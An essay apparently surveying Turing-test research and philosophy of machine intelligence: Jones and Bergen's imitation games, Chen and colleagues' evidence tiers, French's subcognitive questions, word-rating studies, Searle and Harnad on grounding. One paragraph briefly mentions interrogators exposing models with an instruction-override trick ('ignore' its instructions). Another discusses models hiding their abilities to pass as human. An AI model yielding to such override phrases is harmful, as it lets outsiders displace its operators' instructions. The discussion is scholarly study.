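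Some judges may already be better at telling machines from people. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested language models as judges by giving them pairs of dialogues and asking which one was between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 78 per cent of the time and GPT 5.5 about 76 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The text therefore contained clues that some judges could use, so whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person depends on the judge.

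### What interrogators asked and what misled them

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, whereas Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In 61 per cent of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because people have written so much about being in love, or feeling the wind on their face, that a model trained on their writing can easily imitate it. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or used a well-known trick to override the model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few tried either method, and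 those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

Knowing about language models did not reliably help, and neither did using chatbots often. The students did better than the Prolific group with nearly every kind of question, so their advantage can't have come just from asking better questions.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). One pointed to a typing error, and others said they could just tell. The more reliable reasons were how directly a witness handled questions and what the witness did not know. One interrogator correctly chose a witness as the human for not knowing something "that any AI should know". Turing foresaw that a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic, and a modern language model therefore has to hide its abilities in almost every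 subject.

In the games that ELIZA won, many interrogators chose it because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One thought it was sarcastic, and another wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". Its unhelpfulness sometimes made it seem human, whereas in the 1960s it had seemed human because it appeared to understand. Some interrogators may still have felt that somebody was listening, as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

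Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and avoids fitting their idea of a machine. They think this may once have been close to a test of intelligence, when machines were recognizable mainly by their lack of it. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the real issue now "isn't raw brainpower".

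Jones and Bergen's own figures show that failing the test is very weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, which cannot understand a sentence, but without a persona it did no better in the game. GPT-4.5's share of wins doubled when Jones and Bergen asked it to play a shy young person, though the instruction did not make it more intelligent.

It is harder to say what a pass shows. Jones and Bergen deny that GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks alone. They argue that a machine might lose for a superficial reason, but to win it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This does not follow if the interrogators judge by superficial features. When both witnesses converse sensibly and the interrogator looks for slang and typing errors, the witness with more of them will win. But these tricks do not explain how GPT-4.5 kept up a human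 persona. With the same slang, ELIZA would still have had nothing to say about its weekend. A program probably has to converse well to have a chance of winning, and after that its manner may decide the result.

So a win over fifteen minutes is some evidence of a broad ability to converse, but the difference between 56 and 73 per cent may not indicate which model is more intelligent. Jones and Bergen want people to consider the test alongside other kinds of evidence.

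### Evidence without a bright line

The February 2026 commentary in *Nature* that Tim Maudlin attacked with the look-up table does this. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer their own question with a yes, and do not rely on any one test. (One of the four, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the experiments.)

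In passages quoted by Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being good at arithmetic. We infer that other people understand from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way.

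Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for the University of California. The first, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had reached the first two. They did not require the third, because hardly any human would meet it. They also did not require a machine to be free of error, master every subject, or think as people do.

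Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation: accepting the hypothesis that would best account for everything observed. A doctor who sees a rash may suspect measles, and becomes much more confident after finding a fever, a cough and an outbreak at the child's school, though no single sign settles it. Similarly, one good conversation can be explained in many ways, but fewer of those explanations would also account for a system that wins olympiad medals and gives sensible advice about a leaking roof. This argument extends Moor's reading of the Turing test from one test to many.

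Weighing rival explanations is a better method than setting a pass mark, but the result depends on which explanations are considered, and most of the critics think Chen and colleagues overlooked one.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, but that we built language models and know how they work. They generate text by statistically predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which explains their behaviour without reference to understanding. In his view, establishing that a machine has general intelligence would require evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

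No machine could meet this requirement, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. People would also fail it if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The switching of transistors fully explains the number on a calculator's display, but the calculator is still adding. Prediction and intelligence might likewise be two descriptions of one process. "Predicting the next token" also describes only the task that engineers trained the model on, and doesn't explain what the model had to learn to do it well. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account" of how the models' abilities emerged.

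Maudlin's objection that the origin of a performance matters is more careful, because he accepts inference to the best explanation and asks only that it use all the available information. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien than a computer, so he doesn't just prefer flesh or things from Earth. His reason is that the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did and would not be the work of a large team of engineers.

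Maudlin's information can enter the rule of probability for the imitation game in two places. It may lower the odds, before any test, that the machine is intelligent. It may also raise the chance that an unintelligent machine would do well, since engineers have trained it on an enormous amount of human writing. Chen and colleagues can accept both points and reply that their evidence outweighs them, but their appeal to equal treatment does not show that it does. We accept a stranger as intelligent after a few sentences because we already know a great deal about people, and that knowledge does not carry over to a machine.

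Critics say that children learn from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the difference is too vast for this comparison. In her view, a baby recognises a pattern while a model depends on the sheer amount of data. Chen and colleagues are right that slow learners can end up equally good, but the quantity of data still affects what we should infer from a good answer, because the more a model has read, the more likely it is to have come across something similar.

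Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), raise two further doubts about inferring intelligence from performance. The first is that a system trained for a test can do well on it but badly on slightly different tasks in the real world. They cite Eugene Goostman as a program that exploited superficial cues and gullible judges. This objection is strong against any single test and weaker against a large, varied collection of tests, though developers may train for many tests at once.

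Their second doubt is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons reasoned flexibly about people. In a more recent study by Quattrociocchi, language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a firm judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

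That is a real difference, and the researchers found it by observing behaviour, because they looked at confidence and reasons as well as the final rating. The study is therefore stronger evidence against careless tests than against testing in general. Quattrociocchi and colleagues prefer to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is also about what a system can do.

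Part of their case is now out of date. They discounted the open mathematical problems AI had solved by early 2026, arguing that the solutions recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Other critics object to the argument's starting assumptions. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* argues that we must settle what intelligence is before asking how to detect it. This is too strict as a general rule, since people could tell gold from brass, with some mistakes, long before they knew about atoms. The requirement is more reasonable when the new case is very unlike the familiar ones, as a language model is unlike a person. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument to functionalism,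 the theory that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of. Chen and colleagues do need some such assumption, but a functionalist can consider the jobs done inside a system as well as its answers, and so can deny that Block's look-up table thinks.

Two commenters at Daily Nous found the concept of general intelligence unclear. Will Conner pointed to the plausible view that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues admit that language models do not set their own goals independently, and compare them to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner was right that this comparison needs more support. It shows that we can imagine calling an oracle intelligent, but not that its intelligence would be general. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence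 as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. If some of those tasks involve moving about, the demand follows from their own definition.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, goes further and rejects the question. It describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is compatible with there being no bright line, but it conflicts with the tiers, which suggest that the abilities come in order, from conversation up to discovery. Jones and Bergen's results do not fit that order. GPT-4.5 reached the first tier with or without a persona if that tier means sensible conversation, but if it means passing for a person, the model could do so reliably only by playing someone who knew much less than it did.

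## French's questions: whether a body leaves traces in text

Jones and Bergen concluded that the imitation game measures how human a witness seems. The cognitive scientist Robert French had reached a similar view thirty-five years earlier through an argument about bodies. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent. But he thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, so the test would reject every other kind of intelligence. He accepted that someone could in principle build a machine that falls off bicycles, gets scratched by rose thorns and tastes strawberries, but he assumed that no computer would have such experiences in the foreseeable future.

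### The seagull test

French makes his point with a parable about a Nordic island where the only known flying animal is the seagull. Two local philosophers try to define flying. Moving through the air is not enough, because a tossed pebble does that. Staying up is not enough either, because clouds and balloons do, and neither is having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. The philosophers give up on a definition and agree on a test instead. They will watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other an inventor's machine, and may run any experiment they like. They will conclude that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which, and draw no conclusion if they can.

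The seagull test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would also fail it, and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. It tests only for flying like a Nordic seagull. French thinks the Turing test is similarly a test for thinking like a human. He adds that it allows for no degrees of intelligence, although a dog is more intelligent than a sparrow and less intelligent than an eight-year-old child.

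French objects that practically every thinking machine would fail the test, which would make it useless. His parable does not show that something could pass without being able to fly, or to think. To support his objection, he needs questions that a thinking machine could not answer as a person would.

### Flugblogs and dry leaves

People build up associations between concepts over a lifetime, mostly without noticing. French calls a question subcognitive if the answer reveals something about these unconscious associations. His interrogator asks a group of people such questions before the game, then asks both witnesses the same questions. The witness whose answers are closer to the group's average is probably the human.

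The first questions measure how quickly people recognise words. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". To pass, a machine would need associations of the right strength between any two words the interrogator chose. It would also have to get sequences right, since anyone who has baked a cake associates breaking the eggs with the next step.

These are French's weakest examples. The differences are fractions of a second, which would be hard to detect in the time a witness takes to type a reply. A critic may also say that they have nothing to do with intelligence. French expected that objection, so he moved on to questions that look like ordinary matters of judgement.

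French asked how plausible "Flugblogs" and "Flugly" are as names, on a scale from 0 to 10. He made up both words, so a machine cannot look them up. He thinks "Flugblogs" would be an awful name for a breakfast cereal because it calls up "ugly", "ugh", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" starts the same way, but he thinks it suits a child's teddy bear because it also calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and ugliness can be endearing in things that children love. It would not suit a glamorous film star.

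Other questions use only everyday words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but people know that children burrow into piles of them in autumn, and French suggests a rating of about 4. He gives radios a 3 or 4 as musical instruments, and he would also ask about grand pianos as wheelbarrows and banana splits as medicine. The interrogator could also ask for ratings of jokes, advertising slogans or lines of poetry. Turing's own interrogator had already done something similar by suggesting that someone be compared to a winter's day.

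French doesn't think the rules could forbid such questions. Much of intelligence is seeing that something can belong to an unexpected category in some circumstances. Shoes, for example, might be food to someone who hasn't eaten for ten days. Analogies depend on such overlaps, so a rule against asking about them would leave questions like "What is the capital of France?" and little that tests intelligence.

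There is a flaw in French's scoring, however, which these made-up ratings illustrate:

| Question | Group's average | Human witness | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flugblogs" as a breakfast cereal | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| "Flugly" as a teddy bear | 7.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Dry leaves as hiding places | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Grand pianos as wheelbarrows | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total distance from the average | | 7 | 1 |

An interrogator who follows French's rule picks the machine as the human, because the human witness has ordinary quirks, perhaps fond memories of autumn, and the machine has none. The interrogator could fix this by checking how far members of the group usually stray from the average and distrusting a witness who strays too little. In 1990 there was little reason to worry that a machine would be too typical, but a program that has learned from the writing of millions of people might well be.

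### Behind Turing's screen

Turing hid the witnesses to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. French replies that the right questions let the interrogator "peek behind the screen". He imagines a being that is physically like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Cycling, crawling, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor would be different for it, and so would its associations. An interrogator who asked how well trousers would serve as a blindfold might notice the difference at once. The game would therefore reveal the position of the being's eyes, which nobody thinks is essential to intelligence.

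This is an embodied argument against Turing's line, but unlike many embodied critics, who object that typing hides the body, French objects that typing reveals it. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he concluded that there was no need for a harder test that also compares the witnesses' appearance and physical behaviour, because the typed test already picks up physical differences. He thought even the typed test was too hard.

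French needs only a modest version of the embodied claim, that living in a human body causes people to have the associations they have. He believes any intelligence must rest on some network of overlapping associations, though not necessarily a human one. The being with eyes on its knees, for example, is intelligent but fails the test.

French inferred that a machine could get human associations only by living as humans do, and this is the weak step in his argument. He considered programmers who enter the associations by hand or copy them from surveys, and he was right that they would never finish. He did not consider a machine that picks them up from an enormous amount of text. Some stories have children hiding in leaves, and the sounds that make "Flugly" endearing also occur in other words for soft and friendly things. GPT-4.5's victories do not show whether text is enough, because the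 interrogators mostly made small talk.

### Concepts built from perception and action

How much a machine can learn from text depends partly on what concepts are. French cites the linguist George Lakoff for the view that the boundaries of concepts are hard to pin down. Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson had argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract things in terms of bodily experience. We say, for example, that prices rise, that spirits sink, that we grasp an idea or that a welcome is warm. On their account, we think of more as up because we have so often seen the level rise when we pour water into a glass or add to a pile.

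In "Perceptual Symbol Systems" (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a theory of how this might work in the brain. According to the theory, when someone thinks about a hammer, the brain partly re-enacts the states it was in when that person saw, heard and swung hammers. Barsalou was opposing the idea that information from perception passes into a separate system of concepts, where it keeps no trace of the senses it came through.

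The two theories are related but have different implications for text. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, bodies have shaped language, and a machine without a body can learn from text that prices go up and spirits go down. On Barsalou's theory, words prompt readers to re-enact their own experiences. A machine that has had no such experiences would miss much of what a human reader adds, though it might still learn to give the same answers. Both are theories of human concepts, and a machine's concepts, if it has any, might work differently.

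### Colour without sight

People blind from birth provide a partial test, because they learn about colour largely from what other people say. Several studies have found that blind people represent colours much as sighted people do, as Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

The psychologists Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues looked for the limits of this knowledge in a study published in 2019. Blind and sighted adults largely agreed about the size, shape and skin texture of animals, but they agreed much less about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn how animals look by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe. The researchers concluded that blind people work out much of what they know about an animal's appearance from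 what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

In 2021 the same researchers reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But blind and sighted adults reasoned about colour in similar ways. Both thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They gave similar explanations for this and drew similar conclusions about invented objects.

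The blind participants therefore lacked some facts that sighted children know, but they understood why things have the colours they do. An interrogator who asked French's kind of question about colours might mistake a blind person for the machine. This supports French's conclusion that such questions detect a particular kind of experience, which an intelligent being can lack.

Someone blind from birth may understand colour words partly by connecting them with experiences such as peeling bananas, standing in the sun and asking other people questions, so their understanding does not show that language alone is enough. Researchers can use language models to see what a learner can learn without a body.

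### Rating 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of 4,442 English words with those of four models from 2023: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the eighteen rating scales measured qualities such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine something is, which are not directly about the senses or movement. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, including sensations from inside the body. The other five measured how much people experience it through actions of a particular part of the body, such as how much they experience a flower using their torso.

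This resembles French's rating game, with thousands of questions. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced things, the models kept answering that they had no bodies. The researchers then asked how much human beings experience those things. A machine would also need to know this to pass as human in the imitation game.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings resembled a person's as closely as another person's did. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

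| Model | Senses and movement not mentioned (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

French had predicted that a machine without our experience would necessarily do worse than a person. On 13 of the 18 scales, there was no evidence that GPT-4 did worse. Its ratings for vision, touch and actions of the hand and arm were on average closer to individual people's ratings than those people's ratings were to each other's. Because its ratings on these scales were more typical than a person's, a judge using French's scoring would mistake GPT-4 for the human.

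The overall trend still fits what embodied theorists would expect. All four models did best where the question did not mention the senses or movement, and the three weaker ones fell short on every scale that did. GPT-4 may also be further from people on the bodily scales than its results suggest. Xu and colleagues compared it with only 105 pairs of people on each sensory scale and 196 on each movement scale, against 22,730 on the others, and a real difference is easier to miss with fewer pairs. An interrogator who knew these results could ask mainly about sound, where GPT-4 fell furthest short of people.

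Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. One is that people seldom describe their movements in writing. A novelist who has a character pick up a cup, for example, is unlikely to mention the shoulder. The other is that concepts of movement depend more on having moved. More text of a suitable kind might close the gap if the first explanation is right, but would not if the second is. We can't determine from the study which is correct.

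The researchers also suspect that training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on the scales closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and about 26 per cent in Gemini's. But the models differ in other ways too, and the companies reveal little about how they trained them. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4. If it did equally well on the visual scales, images may help models learn such things faster but not be necessary.

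Text is a slow way to learn about the world. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train a model like GPT-3. A child who picks a flower sees it, smells it and feels the stem snap within a few seconds.

### Word associations and dominant colours

In a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell human answers from machine ones. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on three language tasks and three vision tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, the judge saw a finished answer or conversation and could not ask questions. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for each task.

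The task closest to French's questions was word association, in which a person or a model saw a cue word and replied with another word. Human judges correctly identified 58 per cent of the human replies and 47 per cent of the machine replies, an average of about 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A simple program trained on labelled examples did far better, and it still outperformed the judges when it trained on only as many examples as they had practised on.

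This result supports French more than the human judges' scores suggest. His interrogator uses statistics on how people usually reply, rather than a feeling about one answer. Single words evidently differed in ways that could be found with statistics but that most people missed. But those differences need not have come from the lack of a body. The models in this task were old even then, and three of the five simply chose a word close to the cue in a numerical map of word meanings.

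In the colour task, the models and the people both received an image and had to name its dominant colour, so the task does not measure how much a machine can learn about colour from text. Human judges identified 55 per cent of the human answers and 61 per cent of the machine answers. This time the judges did better than the trained program. The result shows that machines with visual input named colours in nearly the same way as people do.

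Zhang and colleagues also gave all six tasks to GPT-4o, a newer model that handles text and images. Judges' average scores against it ranged from 44 to 56 per cent across the tasks, so they could hardly tell it from a person. But the tasks only test finished answers, and a judge who can ask questions may do much better. When judges questioned GPT-3.5 and a person in a live conversation, they identified the machine every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which has much to do with having a body. For example, it refused some questions, knew too much chemistry and physics, and did not reply at human speed.

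### What a gap would prove

GPT-4's ratings suggest that French was right that bodies leave traces in text, but wrong to think that a machine could hardly acquire them without a body. GPT-4 learned about hands from what many people have written about using theirs. How much more a machine could learn about sound and movement from text remains an open question, because the models in Xu and colleagues' main comparison are now three years old.

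This also creates a problem for French's agreement with Turing that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. French thought that a machine could pass only by experiencing the world as people do, so passing would guarantee human intelligence. If a machine can pick up the same associations second-hand, passing no longer guarantees those experiences, and anyone who still thinks it is sufficient for intelligence needs another reason.

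If even the best models continue to rate movement words differently from people, that would be good evidence that they lack some human experience, or that people do not write about it enough, but weak evidence that they do not understand the words. Blind adults who disagree with sighted adults about the colour of bananas still understand a great deal about colour. A failure of reasoning would be stronger evidence. If a model could describe a ladder in detail but could not work out what happens when someone on it leans too far to one side, it would lack the kind of understanding that the blind participants had of colour.

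Even perfect ratings would not prove that a model understands. Someone who had never tasted wine could study thousands of reviews and learn to predict how experts would rate a bottle. This person would know a lot about wine but not what it tastes like, and the predictions would not reveal that gap. Xu and colleagues asked the models for similar predictions about human experience. Good predictions show that a model has learned how people's ratings vary from word to word, but not whether its own words are connected to flowers and ladders or only to other words. Philosophers call this the problem of symbol grounding.

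## Harnad's Total Turing Test and the tests run on robots

The philosopher John Searle raised this problem in 1980, before it had a name, with a thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English while people outside pass in slips of paper covered in Chinese characters. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, identifying them only by shape. Without his knowing it, the slips he receives are questions, and he is returning answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, even if the program does perfectly in the imitation game.

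This conclusion applies to programs, not to machines in general. Searle thought that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the right causal powers might also understand.

### The robot reply

Some critics reply that Searle is only one component and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2012), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends this answer by imagining that Searle writes to a Chinese pen-pal for forty years. If the pen-pal asks in Chinese whether he understands the language, the rules produce a reply that the question is absurd. If someone asks him in English, he truthfully says no. Harnad compares insisting that something in him understands anyway to diagnosing multiple personality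 in a man when there is a much simpler explanation, that he is following rules.

This argument does not quite refute the systems reply, because Searle can report only what he understands, and defenders of the reply never said he would notice any other understanding in the system. But they still have to explain where that understanding comes from. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) concludes from the argument only that if the part that handles the symbols does not understand them, the claim that the system does needs positive support.

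According to the robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, a computer could understand language if it had a body with cameras, microphones and arms. Searle answered by imagining himself in the computer's place. The camera's signals reach him as further symbols, "just more Chinese", and some of the symbols he passes out move the robot's arm without his knowing it. He held that the "computer inside the robot" is still a Chinese room, as *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) puts it. He also noted that anyone who adds cameras and arms concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding.

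### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad turned Searle's puzzle into one about learning. Suppose you have to learn Chinese as a second language with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition contains more words you don't know, so you keep looking words up, on what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. He considers this difficult but not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it, because they already have a language and experience of the world. He thinks learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible, and that a machine with only symbols is in the same position.

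A dictionary with four entries shows where the difficulty lies:

- hill: a small mountain
- mountain: a big hill
- big: not small
- small: not big

The definitions are correct, but they form two circles. Someone who has learned from experience what "hill" and "big" refer to can work out the other two words. Knowing only one of the four is not enough, because it breaks only one circle. Harnad does not require "not" to be connected to the world, because it has a grammatical use but does not refer to anything one could point to. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Harnad and colleagues asked how large the starting vocabulary would have to be for a real dictionary. They later put the smallest sufficient set at about 1 per cent of the words.

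Harnad thinks a robot can learn some words without first experiencing the things they name. In his proposal, the robot must first be able to tell one horse from another, which requires something like copies of the patterns that horses cast on its sensors. It must also be able to call them all horses, which requires picking out the features that distinguish horses from donkeys. If it can do this for horses and stripes, the sentence "a zebra is a striped horse" will enable it to recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

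In 1990 Harnad criticised programs that follow explicit rules for symbols, and he suggested neural networks as part of the solution because they can learn the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. Language models are neural networks, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument was aimed only at symbolic programs, whereas Searle's also covered networks. But a network trained only on text has learned what distinguishes the words "horse" and "donkey" in sentences, not what distinguishes the animals, so a version of the symbol grounding problem still applies to it.

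### From letters to deeds

Harnad distinguishes tests by how much of a person the machine has to match. The typed test, which he calls T2, requires only the verbal ability of a pen-pal. T3, the Total Turing Test, also requires the machine to do everything people can do with the things they talk about, such as recognising, handling and finding them. T4 also requires that the machine's internal workings be indistinguishable from a brain's. Harnad agrees with Turing that a machine should not fail because of its appearance, and appearance is not part of any of the three tests.

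He illustrates the differences with a headache. In T2, a machine has to say it has a headache and keep the rest of its conversation consistent with that. In T3, it might also hold its head in its hands and snap at anyone who touches it. In T4, a brain scan would have to show what it shows in people with headaches.

T3 fixes a defect in T2. When a program types "the cup is on the table", the reader connects the word "cup" with cups, whereas a robot that fetches the cup makes that connection itself.

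Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, also thinks T3 escapes Searle's argument. A computation is the same whatever carries it out, so Searle can take over the computer's job and report that he understands nothing. In principle, he could even do a language model's arithmetic by hand. He cannot take over a whole robot this way, because the robot also has to turn light into signals, which is a physical process and not a computation.

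Searle would say that he can still sit behind the camera and do the rest. Harnad answers that Searle would then be only part of what passed the test. How convincing this is depends on how engineers build the robot. Harnad expected that one could not simply plug senses into a finished symbol system, because picking out the right objects is nearly the whole problem of cognition. But suppose a robot's camera turns light into numbers and a computer does everything else. Searle could then do almost all the work, and it would be odd if the camera made the difference between understanding and not understanding. Even if Harnad is right, he has shown only that Searle's argument cannot prove that the robot lacks understanding, not that the robot has any.

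### Forty years of letters

If symbols alone can pass T2, it is a poor test of grounding. Harnad argued in 2012 that they probably can't, at least not for a lifetime, and that the program in Searle's room "was probably a fiction all along". He suggested that a pen-pal who never had anything to say about the photographs you sent would soon arouse suspicion. He also doubted that something that had never seen, touched or heard anything could describe convincingly how things feel. On this view, a long correspondence indirectly tests the abilities that T3 requires.

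Results with language models have not refuted this claim. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted fifteen minutes, and no one has tested a model over forty years of correspondence. But Harnad's two reasons for the claim look weaker than they did. Many models can now discuss a photograph, though he could reply that a model trained on images has some connection with what it talks about and so isn't a counterexample. That reply doesn't apply to descriptions of experience, and questions about experience did little to expose the models in Jones and Bergen's games.

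A "lifetime" also makes the claim hard to test. A machine might fail after some years because it had forgotten what its pen-pal told it in the first year. That failure would be evidence of a bad memory, not of ungrounded words.

Harnad admits he is surprised by how well language models do, and says nobody can honestly deny the same surprise. He still holds that the models understand nothing. In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (2023), he compared ChatGPT with people who lack a sense. Someone who has never seen green can partly understand it by analogy with what they hear and touch, but ChatGPT has only "a bellyful of ungrounded words". More recently, in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, he said the models "cheat" by drawing on a "Big Gulp" of text from countless people whose own words were grounded.

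This may well be the right explanation, but in 2012 Harnad took success in T2 as a sign that a machine had T3 abilities. If a machine can get a long way by reusing people's words, it might succeed in T2 without those abilities, and a good written exchange is weaker evidence of grounding than he thought.

Other philosophers doubt that a language model's words are ungrounded. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that grounding comes in degrees and along three dimensions: the role a word plays within the system, its links to a community of speakers and its causal links to the world. By this standard, language models understand in "an elementary sense". The paper also discusses a thought experiment that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict what the people at either end will say. Bender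 and Koller thought that the octopus would never grasp the meaning, and that it would fail to give useful help when an islander asked how to fend off a bear with only some sticks. Language models now give sensible answers to questions like that, so the prediction about performance has not held up, though this does not settle whether they grasp meaning.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* goes further and argues that models trained only on text may be grounded, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. On this account, grounding depends on whether something inside the model carries information about the world and is there because training selected it for doing so. When people rate a model's answers for accuracy and engineers train it on those ratings, the facts help determine what training preserves in the model.

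The system is connected to the facts only through the raters. Most people's knowledge of Napoleon also comes entirely from others, so this is not an objection in itself. Harnad would answer that those people have encountered men, horses and hats themselves and can build on that experience. He and his critics disagree about whether a system can get all its connections to the world from others or must have made some of them itself.

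A recent finding shows how much a system can extract from patterns alone. In a seminar abstract posted on Harnad's blog, the psychologist Gary Lupyan reports that language models can translate sentences whose content words have been replaced with nonsense, such as turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". But the model already has English to work from, so its task is like using a known language to decipher an ancient script, rather than learning a first language from a dictionary alone.

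### A community that makes its own language

In "The Truly Total Turing Test" (1998), the philosopher Paul Schweizer argued that even T3 is too easy. A robot that passes it has joined a way of life, including a language, that people had already created. We credit other people with intelligence partly because we know that human beings as a kind created these things. Schweizer therefore wanted to test a kind of machine rather than a single machine, by seeing whether a community of them could develop their own language and culture.

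No single person could pass this test, and none is required to, but human beings as a kind have passed it more than once. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the children, who had no common sign language, created one among themselves within a few years.

Schweizer's test addresses Harnad's complaint about cheating, since machines that started without human text would have no human writing to copy. Today's language models would not qualify, because their abilities come from that text. But the test is so demanding that we could conclude little from a failure. A robot raised among people might understand every word it used, as most people do, without belonging to a kind that could have invented language.

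### Gaze, buttons and a banana

Experimenters have run several tests that use no text or that give the machine a body. All fall far short of T3, because each covers only a small part of what people do with their bodies.

In 2011 Ulrich Pfeiffer and colleagues ran a test that used only gaze. Participants looked at objects on a screen that also showed a virtual face, and an eye-tracker let the face respond by looking at the same object or elsewhere. After a short series of exchanges, participants said whether a person or a program was moving the eyes. It was always a program. When participants thought their partner knew nothing about the task, they were more likely to answer "a person" the more often the face had followed their gaze. Telling them that the partner was cooperative or competitive changed this pattern, so how human the same eye movements seemed depended on what people expected.

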